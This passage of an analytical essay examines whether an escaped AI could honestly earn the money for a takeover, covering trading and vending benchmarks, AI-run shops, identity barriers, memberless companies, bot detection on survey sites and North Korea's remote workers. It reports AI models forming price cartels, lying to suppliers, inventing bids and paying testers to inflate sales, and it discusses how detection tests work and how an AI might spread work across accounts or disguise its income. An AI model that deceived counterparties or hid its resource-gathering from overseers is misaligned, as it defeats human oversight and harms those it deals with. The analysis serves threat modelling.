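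A model tested on past prices may remember them from its training, which is one reason to prefer live tests. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) argues that live tests are the most faithful way to assess AI traders. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live benchmark that had run for two months and has no planned end, so it could eventually provide the years of results that Alpha Arena lacks. The Alpha Arena models are now a year old, and newer ones may trade better, but the professionals they trade against can use the newer models too.

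### A simulated vending machine

Running a business depends less than trading does on outguessing everyone else. A shop can start small and make money by selling ordinary goods for more than it paid for them.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, began studying in late 2024 when AI systems would be able to acquire resources on their own. It built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. Early models performed very poorly. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after deciding that somebody had hacked its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

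The current version gives the model $500 and a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and pay daily fees. Some of the suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000, according to Futurism. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 in July 2026.

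That is 22 times the starting money, or about 4.5 doublings in a year. The Omega Team's money doubles as many times between Friday night and Sunday morning.

### Profit from lying and price-fixing

In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that three earlier Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often, did none of the other things, and made less money.

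Honesty may not explain why Opus 4.8 earned less. The model also did worse on an unrelated Andon Labs test, and at its highest setting it used so many tokens for reasoning that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Either problem could have hurt its business.

The cheating returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

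Models from other companies did similar things. In the Arena version of the test, several AIs run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July round in which all the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 in the hope of taking most of the customers. Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 also invented bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), although Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 deceived less often than the company's other recent models.

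Honest tactics sometimes beat cheating. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won an earlier round with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The claim comes from Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5.

These results bear on whether an AI that sets out to earn money honestly would stay honest. Falsely promising a refund is fraud. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, but it meets the minimal definition of honest earning because customers get the drinks they paid for. The simulations reward only profit, and no customer can take the machine's owner to court. In a real business, a model might behave better than it did in Andon Labs' simulations if it believed that real people would lose money, or worse if it has learned to hide misconduct from testers.

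### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. At one point it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

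Newer Claude models then ran the business with better tools for tracking stock and looking up prices, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to a rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

A second AI named Seymour Cash, added as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It once told Claudius that sales of $2,649.20 left them $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, when the gap was $12,350.80.

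People did a lot of work behind these profits. They delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before it bought anything. They also stopped it from signing a contract to lock in a price for January's onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, and from hiring a security guard for less than the minimum wage. The customers were mostly colleagues who had tired of demanding free things. When Wall Street Journal reporters became the customers, they talked the AI into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

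### Shops and online businesses in 2026

Andon Labs moved on to a retail shop in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave Luna, an AI that runs on Claude, $100,000 to open Andon Market. About five months later, $60,000 was left. An SFGate reporter, quoted on Slashdot, visited the shop and found novelty gifts, a few drinks and no other customers. The reporter noted that revenue was far below the cost of the AI's tokens alone.

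Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he more or less ran the store while the AI kept a checklist. Luna eventually dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the policy it wrote, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

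Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. By mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of over $21,000 and taken about $5,700 in sales, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays accounts of Mona's mistakes, such as ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Both businesses were still losing money in September. Andon Labs blames the losses on high rent and staff costs and expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve.

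An escaped AI would be more likely to try an online business, which needs no premises or on-site staff. In a test by the company Bottleneck Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol had 24 hours, a Mac, $350 and an iPhone app with 61 users. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports five new users and no new revenue.

The agent spent much of the day trying to advertise on websites that blocked it as a bot. It then emailed existing users so often that Bottleneck Labs called the emails spam. It changed the app's price six times and finally gave the app away. It also set up a $99.50 campaign that paid testers to install the app and encouraged them to buy it, which would have made the sales figures look better at the company's expense. The title gives a loss of $447, although the cash balance fell by only $99.50.

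The strongest evidence so far comes from Andon Labs' MMM-Bench, short for "Make Me a Million". Three of the best models available in late 2026 each started five real businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for every one. They had to think of the products themselves and could not send unsolicited messages. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, as Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the breakdown by model:

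| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule too literally, and asked for human help 21 times.

Fable 5.2 was the only one that sold steadily, mostly energy reports for building permits and same-day funeral programmes. Another of its businesses, Translated by Tomorrow, made one sale and lost $104. That business does openly what Marta Reis did under a false name.

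Fable's five businesses took in about 41 cents for every dollar they spent, before the cost of running the model. They would therefore fail the break-even condition, but they may not be far from meeting it. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on them bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 against spending of about $1,710. The businesses also had only three days, and few human founders would have made a profit in that time.

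The models were more honest here than in the vending simulations, though not consistently. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, but Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice and promised customers things it did not yet have.

### Income from AI-made media

Tegmark's Omega Team makes most of its money from entertainment. The nearest real examples are much more modest. Qu and colleagues cite an AI agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through a platform that pays for content. A person presumably set up the agent and owned the account that received the money, in which case the agent gained no starting capital.

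Ten cents a post could still be profitable, because at OpenAI's October 2025 prices for GPT-5, generating 1,000 words cost only a cent or two, plus the cost of any planning the model did. But a blog that earns $200 a week makes about $29 a day, so it would take about 350,000 such blogs, and enough readers for all of them, to match the $10 million a day that the Omegas earn a month after opening their streaming site.

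Producing posts and songs is easier than finding people to read or listen to them. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by uploading hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and using bots to stream them. AI made the music, but according to the indictment, people arranged the uploads, ran the bots and kept the money. The income was fraudulent, even though the songs were real, because the streaming services were paying for listeners who did not exist.

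## Getting paid without a legal identity

An AI that runs a business usually receives money through an account lent to it by a person or company. In Andon Labs' November test, for example, none of the three models had to prove who it was. An escaped AI would have no such backer. If Marta Reis is really a copy working for itself, the furniture maker's $90 has to pass through several institutions that expect the recipient to be a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts and go to court.

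### Following the $90

The first obstacle is the freelance site's identity check. According to Upwork's *Verify your identity as a freelancer*, the site may ask for a government identity document, proof of location, a visual match or a check by phone. The freelancer has seven days to comply, and Upwork may repeat the check later. Upwork also reports a 22% rise in freelancers with a verified identity, and more captchas (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) at sign-in. A copy could perhaps finish a few jobs before anyone asked, and some human impostors have got remote work despite such checks. But once Upwork asked, the copy would need a document it could not honestly provide.

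The rules for crowdwork were stricter. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* required workers to be at least 18, to use their own "human intelligence" instead of robots or scripts, and not to share their account. If Amazon caught a worker using a bot, the site's *Acceptable Use Policy* allowed it to close the account and keep the balance. Tegmark's escaped Prometheus couldn't have earned quite the "honest living" he describes there, because it would have broken its contract with the marketplace even though its customers would have received good transcriptions.

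In July 2026, Upwork published terms for a trial in which outside AI agents can connect to the site and perform certain actions, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to terms of service. These agents presumably act for somebody who already has an account.

Banks are the next obstacle. Marino and Juels (*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, 2025) explain that US "know your customer" rules require financial institutions to identify their customers. Banks can also halt payments and freeze accounts. Mechanical Turk paid workers only through a US bank account or an Amazon gift card, and no two workers could share a bank account.

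Tax authorities also want to know who earned the money. Amazon made workers responsible for their own taxes, and reserved the right to withhold tax and report what it paid them. An AI has no tax number, and if it uses a person's, that person may owe tax on income they never received.

Finally, the copy has to buy server time with its pay. Qu and colleagues point out that this may require a hosting account with its own identity check. The host also wants a customer it can sue. Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot* that the law treats robots as property, so anyone with a complaint against one has to sue somebody else. A host that charges in advance has less reason to worry about this.

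### What a cryptocurrency wallet changes

Creating a cryptocurrency wallet requires nobody's approval, only a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a computer can generate in an instant. The public key gives an address for receiving payments, and the private key lets whoever has it spend the money. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) argued that a program running a network of vending machines could control significant wealth in its own right, because Bitcoin doesn't rely on banks or their customer checks.

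Cryptocurrency payments don't go through a bank, so nobody can reverse them. A client couldn't cancel a payment to Marta Reis after receiving the manual, but if she paid for a server that never appeared, she could neither recover the money nor sue. Her transactions would also be public, since anyone can look up the amounts and addresses on the blockchain, the cryptocurrency's shared ledger, although it doesn't show names.

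A wallet doesn't remove the other obstacles. The furniture maker keeps its money in a bank and would have to buy cryptocurrency to pay her, which few clients would do for one manual. Marino and Juels note that governments can exert control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods. Regulators often require exchanges, and companies that hold customers' keys, to identify customers and stop suspicious transfers. Marino and Juels expect some users to evade these controls, which makes them a weaker barrier than a bank. But an AI that uses only cryptocurrency can deal only with people and firms that accept it.

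Payment companies are building systems for AI agents, most of them designed for agents that act for a person. Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Google all have products that let an agent shop for a consumer. Other systems, such as x402, can work without a consumer by letting one program pay another directly from a wallet. If many AI agents bought services from each other this way, an AI could earn and spend money without dealing with a bank.

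The best-known AI with a wallet, a chatbot called Terminal of Truths, received its starting capital as a gift rather than as pay for work. Marino and Juels describe how it was given a wallet containing a joke currency called $GOAT and promoted the currency, which helped raise the value of its holding to over $1 million. Qu and colleagues add that most agents of this kind still depend on issuing joke currencies, which makes them vulnerable to changes in platform policies.

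### A day to turn $4.75 into $10

In 2026, two AI agents tried to earn money with wallets of their own. In September, the security expert Bruce Schneier published a letter from the first in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender described itself as an autonomous instance of Claude with a rented server, a limited budget for running the model and $4.75 in cryptocurrency. It said it had 24 hours to reach $10 and was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

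The agent reported that in 20 hours no identity check had stopped it, because other obstacles always came first:

| Obstacle | Where the agent met it | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Captchas | Mastodon, Substack and other sites | No |
| Distrust of data-centre internet addresses | GitHub, Hacker News | Probably not |
| Age of the account | A forum that deleted a post because the account was under seven days old | Yes |
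| Two-day wait for payment | Stripe, PayPal, Upwork, Fiverr | Yes, but identity checks might have come next |
| Too little money | A marketplace for AI agents | Only if it earned some elsewhere |

The marketplace in the last row accepted a wallet key that the agent had generated 30 seconds earlier, without an identity check. But the advertised rewards were about twice the money that buyers had set aside. The only task that would pay out in time required a stake of $13.27, nearly three times what the agent had, for a prize pot of $10.50.

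The deadline explains much of this result. The agent had one day, so payment companies that take two days were useless to it, and it had no reason to get as far as their identity checks. Over a month, those checks might well have been the main obstacle, particularly since the agent's rules forbade it to cheat them. It would still have faced captchas and distrust of data-centre addresses.

A second letter, also apparently from an AI agent, described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. Of 257 forums that required an application, eight had hidden or open instructions meant to catch bots. The largest of the eight told any bot to ignore the rest of the form and give the answer to 24+24. The agent said it hadn't applied to any of them.

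It is unclear how much either sender acted on its own. One of Schneier's readers suspected a person pretending to be an autonomous model. Schneier replied "Possibly", and said both letters read like AI writing. The style is weak evidence of autonomy, because a person could have chosen every step and had a model write it up. The reported obstacles are more believable than the autonomy, since anyone can check whether GitHub rejects a data-centre address.

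### A month to cover a server bill

The second trial lasted longer. In a 2026 funding appeal on Manifund, a developer in Poland describes giving an agent 21.50 USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, along with a server and the task of paying for itself. After a month the agent had 22.61 USDC, a gain of $1.11. The developer estimates that the server cost about $10 a day.

At that rate, a month's server bill would be about $300, or 270 times what the agent earned. The developer says costs were about 125 times earnings, which would fit two weeks of costs better than a month. By either figure, the agent earned less than 1% of its costs.

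It seems to have done decent work. It entered 50 bounties, which are tasks with a posted reward, and nobody rejected an entry. It came first twice, once against 128 competitors. All of its income came from bounties, which earned it an average of about two cents an entry. Nobody used the 12 small programs it offered for hire.

The developer then looked for buyers. On August 21, the x402 registry had 15,155 listings, which had brought in about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service accounted for 68% of that, and the median listing made two cents a month. Ten days later, the registry had 14,441 listings. On another marketplace, OpenTask, 290 agents offered services, but nobody had ever signed a contract.

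At $300 a month for a server, all the money passing through the registry would pay for about 107 such agents, or 34 without the gift cards. Agents may also make trades that the registry doesn't record, but these figures give little support to the idea that an AI could already support itself by trading with other AIs.

Anyone can check the wallet's balance on the blockchain, which makes this trial more reliable than the letter to Schneier. But the server cost is an estimate, the agent drafted the appeal, and the developer wanted $8,000 to continue the count. The developer also concedes that one agent run by one person can't show whether agents in general can support themselves.

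A single trial can show that something is possible, but a failed one doesn't prove it impossible, because it could have failed for many reasons. The registry count is stronger evidence because it covers thousands of sellers and others can repeat it. Andon Labs' 15 businesses had bank accounts and still lost money, so a legal identity would not have been enough to make these agents profitable.

### Companies without people

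Bayern thinks that in practice a robot can buy a house and software can make a contract on its own behalf, though he supposes that a hundred lawyers would probably all disagree. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners (called members) normally don't have to pay its debts themselves.

A founder sets up an LLC with an operating agreement that commits it to doing whatever a particular program decides. The founder transfers the program to the company and then leaves, so the company has no members. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) explains that this could work because an agreement can give legal force to whatever a program visibly does. For example, if the agreement commits the company to buying paper whenever the program orders it, the order binds the company. The program makes all the company's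 decisions, though only the company is a legal person.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He points out that some state laws define an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, and argues that a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a law's working provisions. Virginia, for example, lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for adding one. Other states would normally recognise a company that was valid where it was formed, so Bayern's argument only has to hold in one state.

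Bayern concedes that the memberless companies these laws allow differ from his, since people set them up in advance to use later. In Minnesota, an LLC that has had members must by default dissolve after 90 days without any. Courts might well refuse to stretch such provisions to cover a company that software runs indefinitely. Even if courts allowed it, regulators could act against the company and the state could seek to dissolve it. The company would also need a lawyer whenever somebody sued it, and its bank would normally ask which people own and control it.

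Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that a company would give a program an identity, letting it hide that it is a program while it trades and builds up wealth. He connects this directly to AI takeover, and complains that neither novelists nor academics had seriously explained how an AI would gain control. He writes that most US states register companies for a fee without finding out who controls them, so they can't tell which ones have no human in charge. States also compete for the fees, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another.

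LoPucki was less convincing on how such companies would make money. He thought AI researchers might already have solved this problem, because programs could beat the best human players at chess and Go, and most commentators believed equally sophisticated software could run a profitable business. Andon Labs' results suggest this was too optimistic even for far more capable models. His worry about hidden ownership doesn't depend on AIs running profitable businesses, because an AI could also put stolen money into a company.

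### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and five more states had bills pending. Fox News reports that Utah's law stops courts and public bodies from recognising AI systems, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons.

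A law of this kind might not affect Bayern's company, since the company is the legal person and the software only directs it. Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further and would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The ban on leading a business comes much closer to covering what Bayern proposes.

The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to hold people responsible rather than "some machine that somebody hid behind" (Route Fifty, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). A Kentucky bill with a similar purpose would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield against criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

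The Regulatory Review criticises these laws as premature because they settle the question permanently while research on AI minds continues. Qu and colleagues consider a narrower form of personhood, under which people could sue or fine an AI and make it carry insurance. They worry that full personhood would let people escape blame for harm their AI does, so they prefer to let courts seize the AI's funds while the people who enabled or profited from it remain liable.

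### When a person fronts for an AI

An AI without a legal identity can look for a human ally to open the account and sign the contracts. The ally then has all the legal rights, so the AI could control the money only as long as the ally cooperated. If Marta Reis's $90 goes into the ally's bank account and the ally keeps it, the copy can't go to court. Bayern sees the same weakness in a company whose founder stays on as its only member, because the founder could rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits.

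The ally's liability depends on what they know. A person who tells a bank that an account is for their own use, knowing it isn't, may be committing fraud, but someone who takes an honest job from an AI through a site like RentAHuman has probably done nothing wrong.

Blame is harder to assign when an AI pays several people for harmless-looking tasks that add up to a crime. Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp examined this problem under English law, and Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* summarises his findings. Krook considered 20 combinations of people and situations. Only one, a user deliberately getting a model to commit a crime, led directly to criminal liability. In ten, liability depended on the person's state of mind, such as knowledge of the plan or recklessness. In the other nine, the person in that role was not liable.

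These are counts of legal categories, so they don't mean that nearly half of real cases would go unpunished. Krook proposes stricter liability for users, hired workers and developers. He rejects personhood for AI because he sees no workable way to punish software that someone can copy and restart under a new account.

### Whether hiding pays

An AI can do the work and hold cryptocurrency without help, but it needs a person or a company for nearly every other step between finding a client and renting a server. If someone openly lends their name, as Andon Labs did for Translated by Tomorrow, the AI can earn honestly even by the stricter tests, but the money belongs to whoever lent the name. An AI that wants its own money without deceiving anyone has to find customers who will knowingly pay an AI in cryptocurrency. The developer's agent in Poland tried something close to this and made $1.11.

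The agent that wrote to Schneier complained that websites gave it no way to identify itself as a bot and be let in. It said in the first line of every post that it was an AI, but sites refused it just as they refused bots that didn't. "Every incentive in that design points toward concealment," it wrote. For an AI with no backer, this is largely right, because a bot has to pass for a person to get through a captcha.

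It is riskier for an AI to hide what it is when money is involved. An AI may be able to join a forum by saying nothing about what it is, but a bank or Upwork can demand documents, and then the AI has to give up or commit fraud. It may also lose what it has already earned, as a bot on Mechanical Turk could. An AI has much less to gain from hiding if its owner is willing to sign for it.

Few laws punish an AI's operator simply for letting it pass as human. In October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed measures against chatbots that pose as people, as Gioino (2026) reports in *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*. These measures are meant to protect children and have little bearing on an AI that works as a translator under a false name. Laws against AI personhood also don't reward an AI for disclosing what it is, since it still can't own what it earns.

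Some of Schneier's readers suggested that websites charge bots a tiny fee instead of blocking them. This would give bots one less reason to hide, and honest agents could afford the fee. An AI saving up for a takeover could afford it too, and the website couldn't tell it apart from an honest agent.

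## Whether earning is easier to notice than stealing

Suppose Marta Reis translates manuals for a year and nobody asks for her passport. Staff at the freelance site can see how much she has earned, and the furniture maker knows that somebody translated its manual. Neither knows that she is an AI copy or what she is saving for. To stop an AI from saving up for a takeover, people would have to notice the income, recognize that an AI earned it, and find out what the AI means to do with it.

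A thief might get $1 million from one victim in one night, though the victim would probably call the police. A copy that charges $90 a job has no victims, but it needs more than 11,000 jobs to earn as much. Each job involves a client and a payment, and the income may appear in tax records. The copy also has to pay for servers the whole time.

### How the trail grows with income

Say, purely for illustration, that one job in 1,000 makes somebody suspicious enough to investigate. The chance that nobody has investigated after n jobs is then 0.999^n:

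- After 100 jobs ($9,000), it is 90%.
- After 1,000 jobs ($90,000), it is 37%.
- After 11,111 jobs ($1 million), it is about one in 67,000.

The AI could spread the work over 100 accounts. Each would handle about 111 jobs, and roughly one account in ten would be investigated. The AI could accept losing those if nobody connected them to the other 90. The evidence that builds up as the AI works is therefore most dangerous to it when the accounts share something, such as a bank, a server or a writing style.

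Trading leaves less evidence because it has no clients. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests disguising the operation as people renting servers for quantitative finance, and this is a good disguise at first. Trading firms have ordinary reasons to rent a lot of computing power and to keep quiet about how they use it, and the names on the accounts would belong to real people.

The disguise would become less convincing well before the AI completed the 27 doublings it needs. At $1 an hour per copy, its server bill would be about $215 million a year after 13 doublings, which a large trading firm might plausibly pay. After 20 doublings, the bill would be about $28 billion a year, which is normal for a company like Anthropic but would attract questions at a trading firm.

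In the story that Nautilus reprinted, Tegmark's Omega Team limits its Mechanical Turk income to about $1 million a day, partly to avoid attention. Tegmark doesn't say who would notice or why the limit is set there. Since the whole marketplace probably paid out much less than that per day, the team would have stood out at a far lower income.

The team later builds its own data centres, partly because renting so much cloud computing would look suspicious. Outsiders still easily notice the team's income, and some guess that it comes from an AI, but the team's cover stories keep them from learning what the money is for.

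### AI workers on survey and crowdwork sites

Academics who pay people online to take part in research provide some of the best evidence on whether customers can spot an AI worker. They have a strong reason to check, because a machine's answers are often useless to them.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical research abstracts and collected 46 usable summaries. An existing detector had caught only six out of ten summaries that the researchers generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own on examples of the same task. It classified between 33% and 46% of the workers' summaries as AI-generated, depending on the confidence threshold. Reporters repeated the 46% figure from this study when Amazon closed the marketplace.

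Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded keystrokes. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the detector classed all five summaries as human-written. The other 41 summaries involved pasting, but the detector attributed only 15 of them to AI on its stricter setting. Pasting alone is therefore weak evidence of AI use, since many workers had just rearranged pieces of the original abstract.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put AI use at around 30% and found that asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled each other. A customer who buys several hundred might notice the resemblance, even though a single summary would give no reason for suspicion. An AI that runs many copies of itself would have this problem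 on a much larger scale.

In both studies, people owned the accounts and used AI to help them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that could take a whole survey by itself. The program used OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, it invented a consistent person with an age, an income and a level of education.

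The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention-check trials, which use questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. The instructions on one question were for humans to type 17 and for AI models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

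Westwood estimated that the program could complete a survey paying $1.50 for about five cents. That is $30 of income per dollar spent, far more than AI agents have managed on freelance projects. But he produced most of the answers without the slower part of the program, which imitates a person's typing and mouse movements on a live page. He also acknowledged that a fraudster would need accounts on survey sites and have to be picked for surveys.

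Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated their case and treated separate risks as one. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply, and one of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys. Separating the risks is still fair when assessing the earning argument. Finishing a survey shows that a program can do the work, but not that it can collect the pay thousands of times without anybody closing its accounts.

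*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, suggests that this would be hard. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several kinds of AI agent, then kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often failed. One checked for typing that was too fast or too even. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that an AI would read but a person would not see.

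| Who took the survey | Share that failed at least one of the tests |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Participants from Prolific | 6% |
| Participants from Mechanical Turk | 41% |
| Commercial agents working alone | 100% |
| Six agents built to evade detection by experts who didn't know the tests | 100% |
| One agent built by an expert who knew the tests | 0% |

The typing test alone caught every agent in the two rows showing 100%, and it never flagged anyone who took the survey in person. Agents with a human helper were harder to catch, and one commercial product went undetected a third of the time.

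The agent that always got through faced only four of the five tests, because its designer did not try to evade the captcha. It cost $6.23 to run for each $1 survey, so it fell far short of the break-even condition. If costs keep falling at the rate Roodman found, it would break even in about nine months. But its designer had tested it repeatedly against the same survey, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their tests to prevent such preparation.

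The 41% figure for Mechanical Turk may overstate the share of surveys that AI agents took there. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a Prolific-funded study, using a different detector, flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 other companies. The flagged answers were mostly poor, whereas real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure, so Andrew Gordon, who led the study, suspected old-fashioned scripts. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that outsiders can't check its detector.

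According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found that some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. If a marketplace is already full of bad answers from people and scripts, a competent AI is among the workers least likely to draw complaints.

### North Korea's remote workers

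The closest human case to an AI that earns its starting capital is North Korea's use of remote workers. The government sends thousands of skilled programmers abroad, where they take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. When the employer gets working software, the pay is honest, but only in a minimal sense, because the employer doesn't know who the worker is and the money helps to fund weapons.

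North Korean IT workers earned an estimated $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024, according to CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*. US authorities said in May 2024 that such workers had got into more than 300 American companies (IRS, *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme*, 2024).

Publicity and arrests have not ended the practice. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, describes an October 2026 indictment of people who allegedly held jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 through 2025. If so, the scheme continued for over a year after the authorities announced that they had found others like it.

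The jobs in the indictment paid about $3 million in total, or about $43,000 per company. That is well below a year's pay for most American programmers, so many of the jobs probably didn't last long. Individual employers may have noticed something was wrong and dismissed the worker without learning who it was.

Investigators have found these workers in several ways, few of which involve the quality of the work:

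- Typing delays. Amazon noticed that commands from a laptop in Arizona took more than 110 milliseconds to arrive, when a worker in the US should need well under 100. eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* reports that the company traced the traffic to China and cut off the worker within days.
- Screening of applicants. Kell (2025), in *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*, reports that Amazon had blocked more than 1,800 attempts to get jobs there.
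- Shared equipment. The security firm CrowdStrike found workers using the same disguised video device for several jobs, according to Otto.
- Hosts and bank accounts. In one set of actions across 16 states, the Justice Department seized 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers.

Many of the computers come from "laptop farms", homes where a paid helper keeps the employers' laptops running so that the worker abroad can control them. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and took 187 laptops and other devices. One helper named in the October indictment allegedly looked after about two dozen laptops and moved more than $320,000 through accounts under false names.

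Tax records helped less than one might expect because they named the wrong workers. Prosecutors say that the men filed false employment records with the tax and social security authorities in the names of more than 25 real people. Those people were victims, and any who learned of wages they never earned would have good reason to complain. If the worker were invented, such as a made-up translator in Porto, there would be no such victim to complain.

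The FBI says that no single warning sign identifies these workers, because their habits look like normal remote work, and that crude filters would also reject good applicants. The workers now pay Americans to attend interviews and take drug tests for them, and some pass the work on to freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria. CrowdStrike expects the Texas raids to have only a limited effect.

An AI would differ from these workers in ways that cut both ways:

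- An AI could do most freelance work without a laptop farm. For a salaried job it would need the same human helpers, and they are the part of the scheme that American police can reach.
- A programmer in China has little to fear from American police and can go back to work under a new name. An AI runs on somebody's servers, and the owner can switch them off, although copies elsewhere would carry on.
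- People in a large workforce differ from each other. Copies of one model are likely to write, type and make mistakes in similar ways, so anyone who learned to recognise one could look for the rest.
- American investigators already know that North Korea sends out such workers and why. An unknown AI would not start out under the same suspicion.

Even so, the case shows that ordinary work under false names can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for a hostile project, even while people are looking for it. The scheme relied on thousands of skilled people and a government to organise them, which an AI with a few copies would not have.

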